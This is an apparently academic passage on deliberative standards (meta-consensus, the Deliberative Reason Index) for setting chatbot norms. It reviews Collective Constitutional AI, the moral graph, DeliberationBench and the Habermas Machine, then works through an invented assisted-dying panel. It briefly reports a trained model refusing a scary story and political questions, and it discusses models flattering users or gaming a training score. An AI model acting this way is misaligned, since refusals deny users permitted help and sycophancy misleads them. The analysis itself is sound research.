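Four designs show what organisers collect. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) had Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) used a chatbot to interview people about their values and built a "moral graph" from the answers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on chatbots in 2023, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) later used the results as a benchmark for language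 models. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reported on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group. Participants discussed British public policy, but the same procedure could handle questions about AI.

| Design | Task for participants | Kept | Lost | Considerations and rankings | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
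| Collective Constitutional AI | Vote on short rules and add new ones | 75 widely supported principles | Rules that divided people or had little support | Votes on rules, no rankings | No |
| Moral graph | Describe what matters in a situation and judge which of two values is wiser there | Values, and the judgements that link them | Slogans and political positions | Values in each person's own terms, no rankings of replies | Only what people reported afterwards |
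| Deliberative Poll on chatbots | Rate proposals, discuss them, rate them again | Ratings of every proposal | Who moved and why, once the results are averaged | Ratings that could become rankings, no list of considerations | Yes |
| Habermas Machine | Write an opinion, rank group statements, criticise the winner | One group statement | Losing statements, and any reasons the winner omits | Reasons in free text, a position on one claim | For positions, not for reasons |

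### Votes on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI. A language model picks whichever of two possible responses better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and developers then train the chatbot on those choices. The list of principles is called the constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, drew up a second constitution from public votes and trained one model on each constitution.

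The 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, and all had some familiarity with generative AI. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant ideas. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Removing it would be harder to defend for an AI agent that can send e-mail.

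Polis sorted people who voted alike into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could pass with about 85% agreement in both groups, or with 72.3% in one if everyone in the other agreed. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements failed. The researchers then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles.

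Participants read each other's statements but couldn't reply or ask for reasons, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to deliberation. They also voted only once, so there are no before and after results to compare. Even a single DRI score can't be calculated, because nobody ranked any options and each person voted on too few statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, which covers a seventh of the list. If Polis had assigned statements at random, any two participants would have voted on about five of the same ones, far too few for a useful correlation.

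### What the filter removed

One statement that failed said the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another said it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues had written both, included them in the 21 statements that started the vote, and marked them as potentially controversial. The opinion groups split over them, and neither was included in the constitution.

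If 90% of one group and 30% of the other support putting the common good first, and the figures are reversed for liberty, both statements score 0.27 and drop out. The common-good statement fails even if the group that favours it is twice as large as the other, which gives it 70% support overall. Each group can therefore in effect veto the other's rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which doesn't quite describe the filter. The description fits better within each group, since a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group has no veto.

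Leaving out disputed subjects is a sensible way to avoid imposing a rule on people who reject it. But meta-consensus is about disputed values, since hardly anyone needs persuading that a value like honesty is legitimate. A participant who puts liberty first might still accept that the common good should count for something, and a consultation looking for meta-consensus would record that. In this vote, she could only say whether one value should come before the other. If she passed because she found both values compelling, her pass lowered a statement's score as much as a disagreement would have.

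Part of the loss came from the wording. A rule that the AI should consider both liberty and the common good might have passed easily but settled little, since people can share abstract values and still disagree about how to weigh them, as Fuerstein argued about abortion.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. They found that opinion on most statements was lopsided. The median score on their polarisation index was 0.25, on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when the votes split evenly. They conclude that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. This is true of the statements taken one at a time, but the hard cases arise when two popular principles conflict.

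Even a popular principle can be misapplied when nobody has recorded why people supported it. The public constitution includes a principle favoring the "least scary" response. Asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model began one about a girl alone at home. The people who voted for the principle were probably thinking of a menacing AI, but the vote didn't record their reasons.

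The publicly trained model also declined political questions more often. Its answers matched Americans' opinions less well across the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to these refusals and to the principles on impartiality. A constitution made up of principles that nearly everybody accepts may tend to produce a model that avoids disputed topics, though a comparison of two models can't establish that. The researchers published the votes, so anyone can study the statements that the filter rejected.

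### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues also object to such filters because they think popular statements are too vague to guide a model, and that values with broad support represent "the fat middle of wisdom" when people's values can improve as they learn. Two of the six vague statements they quote are poor evidence, because neither is in the constitution. Huang and colleagues list one, that the AI should not give advice, among the rejected statements. The other is about correcting historical injustices, which none of the 75 principles covers. But the constitution does include criteria such as "most worthwhile" and "the most good qualities", so the complaint about vagueness is partly justified.

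The moral graph starts from a narrower idea of what a value is. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria for choosing that matter to people beyond the choice itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only intimacy is a value in this sense.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes a study of a representative sample of 500 Americans, which used three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. A chatbot asked each participant what they would pay attention to in that situation, and summarised the answer on a "values card" with a title and a short list of criteria. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who had learned to choose by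 it would no longer need the other, because it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else. These judgements form a "moral graph", each linking two cards in one context.

Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a Christian girl who asks a chatbot what to do about a pregnancy. Participants supplied criteria such as whether the chatbot could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and whether it could help her find people with more life experience. Someone who held one of these could probably accept the other as legitimate, and a single reply could satisfy both. That is harder to imagine for the rules that the researchers compare with them, "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader". The interviews therefore seem to put values into a form that makes normative meta-consensus easier to reach.

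Public consultations on AI behaviour may fail to record the belief that causes a dispute. A participant who says "Abortion is Murder" is asked about meaningful choices she has made and what she paid attention to when she made them. If she believes that a fetus has the same right to life as a child, her account of how she once comforted a friend may not mention that belief. An organiser looking for epistemic meta-consensus would want to know whether other participants find it credible.

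The graph also records which values participants judged wiser in a situation, which is a slightly different question from whether they thought a value legitimate. Calling a value wiser means that it should guide the response in that situation, so agreement about this is closer to normative consensus than to meta-consensus. Values that lose a comparison stay in the graph, where researchers can find them. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the final graph fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. This suggests that people will accept a result that goes against them, though someone can accept a procedure as fair and still think that a rival value doesn't belong in the discussion.

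Intersubjective consistency can't be measured here, mainly because each participant describes values in their own terms instead of rating a common list, and the graph contains no rankings of possible chatbot replies. Participants said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them, which is encouraging but doesn't show what changed. The researchers could have calculated a DRI if participants had all rated the same set of cards and ranked five possible replies to the girl, both before and after hearing from each other.

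### The Deliberative Poll and DeliberationBench

In the Meta Community Forum on Generative AI Chatbots, which the Stanford lab ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook, people discussed AI behaviour with each other. Hewitt and colleagues used the results for the 393 American participants, who rated 34 proposals on six topics, such as how human-like a chatbot should be, which sources it should use, and whether it should give everybody the same answers or personalise them. The participants rated the proposals again after the usual briefing and discussion.

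The data aren't filtered, so they include proposals that split the participants evenly as well as ones that everybody likes. Researchers could convert each person's ratings on a topic into a ranking, with ties, although proposals on the same topic aren't always alternatives to each other. Standardisation versus personalisation looks like a suitable topic for the test of single-peaked preferences that List and colleagues applied to other Deliberative Polls.

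Calculating a DRI would also require a list of considerations, but the benchmark contains only proposals. The lab may have more data, since some earlier polls included factual questions. If both questionnaires had included such a list, the forum would have supplied 77,028 pairs of people, compared with 66 for the Bloomfield jury.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed using the changes of opinion in Deliberative Polls as a standard for telling acceptable influence by a chatbot from manipulation. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion on a tax should move might still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to move it. They took 65 proposals from four polls, three of them on American politics. Then 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and a control group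 talked about travel.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about AI (p = 0.01), but not in the control group. The six models had similar effects. The researchers see these results as early evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable, but warn that the same shift can come about in different ways and that developers shouldn't train models to match the benchmark.

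The spread of opinions supports that warning. In the polls, participants' ratings moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the chats, ratings were slightly more spread out and the partisan gap had hardly changed, though the difference in spread between those who discussed the topic and the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Average ratings still moved in similar directions in the polls and the chats, but the narrowing occurred only in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

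DeliberationBench and the DRI can give different results for the same discussion. In the invented example used earlier to explain the index, Alma, Bruno and Carla talked about the Bloomfield Track and their DRI rose from −0.13 to 0.80, although nobody's ranking changed. A benchmark based on average opinion change would record no effect. Conversely, a persuasive briefing might move everyone's ratings in one direction without changing their reasons, and the benchmark would treat that shift as the one for chatbots to reproduce. Hewitt and colleagues admit that briefing materials always involve some selection. Calculating a DRI for each poll would give some indication of which shifts should serve as a standard.

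### The Habermas Machine

Groups of about five people worked through three questions in an hour. At the start they rated how far they agreed with a claim on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". For each question, every participant then privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons. One language model drafted 16 group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each person would rank them. After a simulated election, the system showed the group several of the winning drafts. Participants ranked those, criticised the favourite and ranked a revised set. At the end they rated the original claims again.

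Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Flechtner argues that such preferences show only that the model can find wording people like. Participants never talk to each other, and a statement might win because they have taken in one another's reasons or because everyone can accept its framing. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong.

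Besides preferences between statements, Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement, which is the share of a group that agrees with a claim minus the share that disagrees. It rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among 372 other people who read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement. The effect may not depend on AI, since views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

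This shows that people's conclusions moved, which Flechtner's account of the evidence leaves out. It doesn't show that they had integrated anyone else's reasons, and some of the participants' own reports support Flechtner's suspicion. In 60.3% of rounds, people said their view had not changed. In 66.6%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph. Both must have been true in at least 26.9% of rounds, so in those rounds the machine had put an unchanged view into better words.

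Another of Flechtner's arguments seems weaker. Language models did poorly on the DRI surveys, and Flechtner infers that a system built on predicting people's rankings may share the weakness. But Tessler and colleagues trained the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings, and the new participants then judged the statements for themselves, so bad predictions would have led to statements that people disliked.

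The evidence on minority positions is mixed. Groups disagreed at the start of about 77% of rounds. The majority then grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so views drifted towards the majority overall. Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to each side by converting every text into a list of numbers and placing it on a line between disagreeing and agreeing with the claim. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticisms had an effect.

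However, a text's place on that line depends on which side it favours. A revised statement could move towards the minority by softening its conclusion, without mentioning any of the minority's reasons. Outside raters saw no significant difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority's view.

This design may come closest of the four to recording meta-consensus, although nobody designed it for that. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement needn't express a single opinion, and that people may endorse one as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". If a statement on lowering the voting age set out both sides' concerns and people on both sides endorsed it, that would be fair evidence that each side regarded the other's concerns as legitimate. The researchers have published their data, so someone could count how many winning statements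 include the minority's reasons and check whether the majority still endorsed those statements.

Intersubjective consistency can't be measured with the same data, because each person takes a position on one claim per question and a correlation requires several options. Participants also ranked group statements, but the revised set contained different statements from the first, so the rankings can't show how views changed. Flechtner proposes a DRI-type evaluation, which would require surveying participants on considerations and policy options at the start and end of the hour.

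### Whether anyone has calculated the index

Huang, Hewitt, Tessler and their colleagues do not report a DRI for these exercises, and the moral graph lacks the rankings needed to calculate one. As of 2026, Flechtner was still suggesting that the Habermas Machine be evaluated with the index. Organisers of some other AI consultation may have used the index. The language model scores discussed earlier can't substitute for a measure of the public's views on what a model should do, because they come from models' answers to surveys on subjects like bridges and energy.

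A Deliberative Poll would need the fewest additions, and the Polis exercise could supply its statements. The 75 principles in the constitution would be less suitable because most people agree with nearly all of them. Many participants would rate them much the same, so the correlations would depend on small differences between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The rejected statements would be more useful. Participants could rate the statements on liberty and the common good along with a few dozen others, then rank several ways for a chatbot to answer the girl who asks about abortion. It might decline, set out the arguments on both sides, ask about her beliefs, suggest someone to talk to, or give a recommendation. The researchers could then see whether people who disagree about liberty and the common good disagree to a similar degree about what the chatbot should say to her.

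## Arguments for and against this standard for AI norms

Organisers could run a survey like that on almost any hard question people ask a chatbot. It is less clear whether developers should judge the results by meta-consensus and intersubjective consistency. The arguments are easier to weigh against a single example. The panel below is invented, including its members and figures.

### A panel on assisted dying

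A woman with an incurable illness asks a chatbot whether assisted dying would be right for her. Some countries let doctors help such patients die at their request, and others treat it as a crime. The chatbot's developer recruits a panel of 60 people by lottery in a country that allows assisted dying and asks them how the chatbot should answer. Before and after a three-day discussion, each member sorts six considerations from "most agree" (1) to "most disagree" (6) and ranks four options. A real survey would be much longer. The tables include the final answers of two members, Ingrid and Tomas.

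| Consideration | Kind | Ingrid | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of sound mind should decide how their own lives end | Value | 1 | 6 |
| A life keeps its worth through illness and dependence | Value | 5 | 2 |
| A company should not use its product to take sides on moral questions | Value | 4 | 1 |
| Many people who ask have pain or depression that treatment would ease | Belief | 3 | 4 |
| People who get no answer will find a worse one elsewhere | Belief | 2 | 5 |
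| A chatbot cannot tell whether relatives are putting pressure on the user | Belief | 6 | 3 |

| Option | What the chatbot does | Ingrid | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Gives only contact details for a doctor and a helpline | 4 | 3 |
| Support | Asks how she is and discusses pain relief and care, but explains the law only if she asks again | 3 | 2 |
| Inform | Explains the law where she lives and the main arguments on each side, without giving a view | 1 | 1 |
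| Advise | Helps her work towards a decision and gives a view if she wants one | 2 | 4 |

Normative meta-consensus would mean that members accept all three values as legitimate, however they rank them. Ingrid, who cares most about the woman's right to choose, would accept that an answer must not imply that a dependent life is worth less. Tomas, who thinks assisted dying is wrong, would accept that the woman's own wishes count.

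If members reached epistemic meta-consensus, they would accept the three beliefs as credible and relevant. Tomas doubts that people who get no answer end up somewhere worse, but he could accept that a sensible person might believe it and that it matters if true. Members might also find it credible that assisted dying saves hospitals money, but agree that this is irrelevant to how to answer her.

Preference meta-consensus would mean members agree on which options are acceptable and how they relate to each other. They might rule out Decline, or place the four options on a line from least to most engagement with the woman's question. Ingrid's and Tomas's rankings both fit that line. A member's ranking would not fit if she put Advise first and Decline second because she thinks half a conversation about death is worse than none.

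### What a developer would gain

Suppose the panel reaches all three kinds. Tomas can still think that assisted dying is wrong, whereas a developer who insisted on consensus would probably have had to argue him out of it or keep the subject off the agenda. Anthropic's filtered public vote, for example, dropped the rules that divided people.

The survey would also reveal agreement that rests on incompatible reasons. Ingrid and Tomas both rank Inform first, so a vote would count them as agreeing. Their rankings of the options correlate at 0.4, but their rankings of the considerations correlate at −0.77. Ingrid wants the woman to have what she needs to choose, while Tomas wants the company to keep its opinions to itself. If the woman then asks for help with a letter to a clinic, Ingrid would want the chatbot to help and Tomas would not. Chatbots often get follow-up requests like this, so a rule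 without shared reasons will probably fail sooner here than it would for a road.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. It compares how closely they follow the decision processes of different organisations. In one domain, models that scored very differently on following the process were about equally accurate in their outputs, so someone who checked only the outputs could not have told which organisation's values a model was applying.

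A developer would also learn which values any rule must take into account. Inform respects the woman's choice and keeps the company neutral, but it doesn't address the chance that she has treatable pain or depression. The developer could fix this by having the chatbot ask how she is coping and mention palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the illness. The same list of values would help with related questions, such as whether to refuse further treatment. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this "deliberative economy", meaning that once people accept a set of beliefs as credible and relevant, they don't have to debate the fundamentals again whenever somebody makes a claim.

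The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) provides only one of the three gains, exposing mismatched reasons. The other two depend on knowing which considerations members accept as legitimate, and the organisers would have to ask about that separately.

### Who writes the survey and who takes part

Whoever writes the statements and options decides much of the result. The developer might leave out a fifth option, transferring the woman to a trained counsellor, because counsellors cost money. The panel could then reach every kind of meta-consensus and a high DRI without considering what may be the best answer. Dryzek and Niemeyer also object when an observer specifies the dimension along which people should arrange the options, instead of letting participants discover it. A developer who opens the first session by asking how far the chatbot should engage with such questions has already specified the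 dimension.

The best reply is to have an independent team write the survey instead of the developer. The team could draft it from public debate, publish the draft, and let members add statements and options on the first morning, before anyone answers it. The organisers could add ideas that came up later to the final survey and report those answers separately. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the developer would still choose the question and the budget and decide what to do with the result.

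A harder objection is that the understanding 60 people reach in three days stays with those 60, while the chatbot may have millions of users who never heard the discussion. A lottery of that size may well include nobody who is dying, although dying people have the most at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, but the DRI gives every pair of members the same weight.

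Many users will also live in countries where assisted dying is a crime. A separate rule for each country would be simplest, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons why local principles are not enough. A society may widely support oppressive practices, decent societies come into conflict because their moral views differ, and developers cannot easily split a global technology into national versions.

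Simulated publics would be a cheap way to cover more people. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper from the organisation DemocracyNext, objects that a synthetic population "learns nothing, listens to no one" and leaves no citizen more capable. That is true, but a real panel also does little to make users who were not on it more capable.

A better reply is that the list of considerations may be accepted in more countries than the ranking of options. A second panel, in a country that bans assisted dying, might accept the same six considerations as legitimate and still prefer Support. The developer would then have one shared account of what is at stake and two different defaults. If both panels had answered the same survey, researchers could calculate the consistency of pairs made up of one person from each country. If those pairs were much less consistent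 than pairs within a country, the panels would probably understand the issue differently. Such comparisons would take many panels, and no published study appears to have tried them for AI norms.

### Unacceptable values and flattering scores

A member of a deliberating group might say that people who are a burden on their families ought to consider dying. Theorists disagree about who may rule a value out, but this one would fail Mouffe's test because it subordinates people who depend on others. Critics can therefore argue that a standard based on accepting other people's values must either accept this one or rely on a further principle to exclude it.

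A defender can accept a further principle that excludes some values, because Dryzek and Niemeyer never claimed that every value is legitimate. It would be useful to require organisers to record what they excluded and why. It also helps to separate the reasons a panel accepts for a rule from the way a chatbot talks to people. The panel can refuse to count "she is a burden" as a reason for any rule, and the chatbot can still talk kindly to a woman who says she feels like a burden.

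Human rights could set an outer limit on which values count, but they would not settle the assisted dying debate. Gabriel notes that negative rights, which forbid harming people, have wide support but give little guidance beyond that. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. People on both sides of the debate also appeal to rights.

The objection about scores applies once a developer needs a good one. Flechtner warns that a metric which "hardens into a gate" changes what counts as good deliberation. The earlier calculations suggest several ways to cheat. Chance alone gives a higher score when there are more options, so the organisers could raise the score by splitting each of the panel's options into two variants, without anyone reasoning better. They could also drop statements that everyone accepts, or remove a few members whose answers lower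 the score.

Organisers can guard against this by using the index as a diagnostic and setting no pass mark. They could also publish the survey and scoring formula before recruiting anyone, and have an outside team do the scoring. Flechtner recommends reporting the quality of the discussion and the diversity of the group alongside the DRI, which makes it harder to improve one figure by worsening another unnoticed. These safeguards seem adequate for a panel of people.

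They seem less adequate for another of Flechtner's suggestions, rewarding language models during training for coherence between considerations and preferences across several perspectives. This training would deliberately target the score. Flechtner concedes that the index records only a "behavioural signature" of reasoning, and a model trained this way might learn to produce the signature without the reasoning.

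### Coherent reasons for an unsafe rule

Suppose that all 60 members come to believe that anyone who asks about assisted dying has thought it through, and they all rank Advise first. Their answers match perfectly, so the DRI is 1. The next person to ask may be a sixteen-year-old in a crisis. The panel's rule would be dangerous for that user, and the developer could not tell this from the score.

A rule can also be unfair despite a high score. Flechtner acknowledges that the DRI does not measure power or recognition. If the panel's two disabled members gave up arguing and adopted the majority's view, the group's answers would look more consistent.

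Supporters of the standard reply that consistency was only ever one of several tests, and that someone else must judge the group's conclusions. *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, a summary by the European trusted-AI research centre CERTAIN, describes an argument that neither purely democratic procedures nor rule by experts can justify an AI system's values. The paper it summarizes proposes combining expert judgement and public input with institutional safeguards.

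That is sensible, but it doesn't settle who decides when clinicians and citizens disagree. In the invented case, clinicians could explain at the start which answers they consider dangerous and why. Members could then question those limits, and the clinicians would have less need to overrule the panel afterwards. Some limits, such as how the chatbot responds to someone in immediate danger, should probably not depend on the panel.

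### From shared reasons to an answer

The most obvious objection is that the woman needs a reply, and the panel could agree on everything that meta-consensus requires while leaving all four options open. Declining to answer is one of those options, so the developer can't avoid choosing. The DemocracyNext paper lists a shared decision as one of the three main requirements of deliberation. Flechtner notes that aggregative democrats, who see democracy mainly as a fair way of adding up preferences, would care more about distortions in how preferences are added up than about the reasoning beforehand.

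This is a decisive objection to using meta-consensus alone. Its defenders can reply that meta-consensus prepares people for a choice, and that making the choice takes a further step. Dryzek and Niemeyer make this point about voting, which they think produces better outcomes when people already agree on what the choice is about.

**A vote.** Suppose everyone's ranking fits the line from least to most engagement, and the members' favourites are as follows.

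| Decline | Support | Inform | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 | 22 | 13 |

Inform would beat Support by 35 to 25 and Advise by 47 to 13, and at least 35 members would prefer it to Decline. It would win even though 38 of the 60 would rather have something else. However, members who expect a vote may attend to the options and stop explaining themselves, as Veri and Niemeyer suspect happens in real forums. The organisers could count the private rankings in the final survey instead of holding a show of hands. But if members knew those rankings would decide the matter, the survey would in effect be a ballot, and some might rank strategically. It might help to have the panel write down its shared considerations before anyone mentions a count.

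The developer could make Inform the default and let users switch to any other option that the panel agrees is acceptable. If members accept Support, Inform and Advise, users could choose among the three. Researchers call this kind of adaptation steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of it.

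Letting each user decide suits Ingrid better than Tomas, since it already gives priority to individual choice. It also does badly on the consideration about relatives, because a woman under pressure from her family may choose the settings they want. On the technical side, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can rely on stereotypes when responding to a demographic label. A user who mentions that she is Catholic might get a caricature of Catholic teaching instead of an answer she recognises.

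An AI's answers can present the range of reasonable views, an approach known as Overton pluralism after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method for training even a single small model to do this. It is hard to know which views belong in the range. Wu and Bodhwani require evidence that real people hold or accept them, because a model can produce many different answers that nobody supports. A panel that has reached meta-consensus provides that evidence, so this approach uses the panel's work most directly. Among the 29 studies that met their strictest criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found only four on Overton pluralism, and none that checked the range against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

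A list of viewpoints may be little comfort to someone who is ill, and a chatbot may not keep presenting several views through a long conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human approval leads models to agree with whoever is talking to them, which can undo pluralism for the individual user. If the woman keeps saying that she is a burden, the chatbot might drift into agreeing. The paper recommends that a model make clear how partial any view is, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons, not under pressure. Flechtner would add that a chatbot that lists both sides has not weighed them itself. Flechtner does approve of using chatbots to offer people considerations they might have overlooked, which leaves the weighing to the woman.

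Whatever the rule, the developer could publish it with the considerations behind it, those it overrides, and the members' objections. Tomas would see that his concern about neutrality shaped the rule and that his moral objection did not. The developer could commit to reviewing the rule after two years, or sooner if the law changes or evidence appears that users who got no answer were harmed. Publication and review are also the best available reply to the objection about scale, since users who weren't on the panel could at least read and challenge its reasons. Critics may say that a company can publish reasons and ignore every challenge, so somebody outside it would need the power to call a review.

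A developer could combine these approaches by taking the default from the members' rankings, having the chatbot mention views the default leaves out, letting users adjust the default, and publishing the reasoning. But each addition makes the rule harder to explain to someone who just wants to know what the chatbot will do.

### Rival standards

Other theorists begin with the same disagreement and ask for something different.

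| Standard | What it requires | What it might give the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | People endorse one principle, each for their own moral reasons | A ban on pressing anyone towards death |
| Veil of ignorance | People choose principles without knowing their own position or beliefs | Extra protection for the users most at risk |
| Fair process | People have a fair say in selecting principles | Whichever option the process selects |
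| Pluralistic alignment | The model reflects a range, a chosen perspective or a population | Several possible answers |
| Contractualism | People with different values could agree to the norm | A norm for how an assistant should treat a patient |

Gabriel argues that aligning AI is a problem that is "political not metaphysical". In his view, designers need principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory, which they could not convince everyone of anyway. He considers three sources for these principles: an overlapping consensus (he looks to human rights), hypothetical agreement behind a veil of ignorance, and social choice, including democratic endorsement.

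An overlapping consensus would give the developer more than meta-consensus does, because it ends in a principle. Ingrid could endorse a ban on pressing anyone towards death because pressure undermines choice, and Tomas could endorse it because every life has worth. Gabriel thinks it is good when people support a principle for different reasons. Niemeyer and Dryzek, by contrast, think that agreement without shared reasons falls short of intersubjective consistency, so an agreement can meet one standard and fail the other.

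Which is right seems to depend on how much interpretation the principle needs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer cite, thinks people who support religious toleration for different reasons end up with different kinds of it, and disagree in the disputes where they need the principle most. Ingrid and Tomas might likewise disagree about whether naming a clinic counts as pressure.

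Gabriel sees the same danger in AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but diverged substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. People can support a narrow prohibition for different reasons without harm because it leaves little to interpret, but it matters much more that they share an understanding of why they chose a rule when the chatbot must extend it to new requests.

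Behind a veil of ignorance, members would choose without knowing whether they were the patient, a relative or the frightened teenager. Gabriel expects people in that position to choose safety and perhaps opportunities for human control. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can evaluate principles more easily than data sets of separate choices. The veil corrects for unequal stakes, which the DRI does not account for. But it also hides people's moral beliefs from them, which are what Ingrid and Tomas disagree about. As an exercise, panel members could rank the options once as themselves and once as if they might be anyone affected.

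In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should align with principles that fair processes produce, because developers owe a justification to the people whom AI systems affect. They reject the view that AI should simply follow its users' intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete and poorly justified. The fair-process standard gives even those who voted against Inform a clear reason to accept it. It doesn't show whether the voters understood each other, though the DRI might help to do so.

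Gabriel's earlier paper lists the ideal qualities of such a process, and the invented panel falls well short of them. It is procedurally fair if someone other than the developer writes the survey. It is not comprehensive or truly inclusive, because it covers one question in one country, and it is not concrete without a further step. Gabriel wants principles that remain stable over time, but also a process that can cope with widespread moral error. These aims are in tension, and a scheduled review is a reasonable compromise.

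Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three types of pluralistic alignment: Overton, steerable and distributional. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a population do. This suits a simulated opinion poll better than a conversation. If the chatbot chose its responses in proportion to the panel's favourites, the woman would have a 15% chance of a refusal and a 22% chance of advice, for reasons unrelated to her.

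A model can also match the whole population's answers while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that swapped the two percentages would still predict the overall 50% correctly. Wu and Bodhwani therefore require researchers to state whose preferences define success, and organisers of deliberative panels should do the same.

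These types describe how a model should handle disagreement, and meta-consensus describes what people might achieve by discussing it, so the two can work together. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that pluralistic approaches replace one contested target with many. It also notes that setting a target by democratic representation runs into impossibility results like Arrow's. The second problem is easier when the options can be arranged on one line that fits every member's ranking, as they can on this panel. Nobody knows whether the rankings of a chatbot's users across the world would fit one line.

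Contractualists judge a norm by whether people could agree to it despite their different values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this to AI and acknowledges that people may be unable to agree. It answers that they can agree on norms more easily than on a way of ranking all outcomes, and that they have reason to negotiate at least to avoid the worst outcomes. On assisted dying, they might agree to ban pressure and require mentioning care, but still disagree about whether to choose Support or Inform.

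*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to systems that must reason with limited time and computing power. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which could both identify principles and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning. A chatbot that works out what people would agree to has to know how they connect reasons with choices. Language models tested on the DRI did this less well on average than people who had deliberated. A developer could test such a system on the panel's question by having it predict what Ingrid, Tomas and the other 58 would accept, then comparing the prediction with what they accepted.
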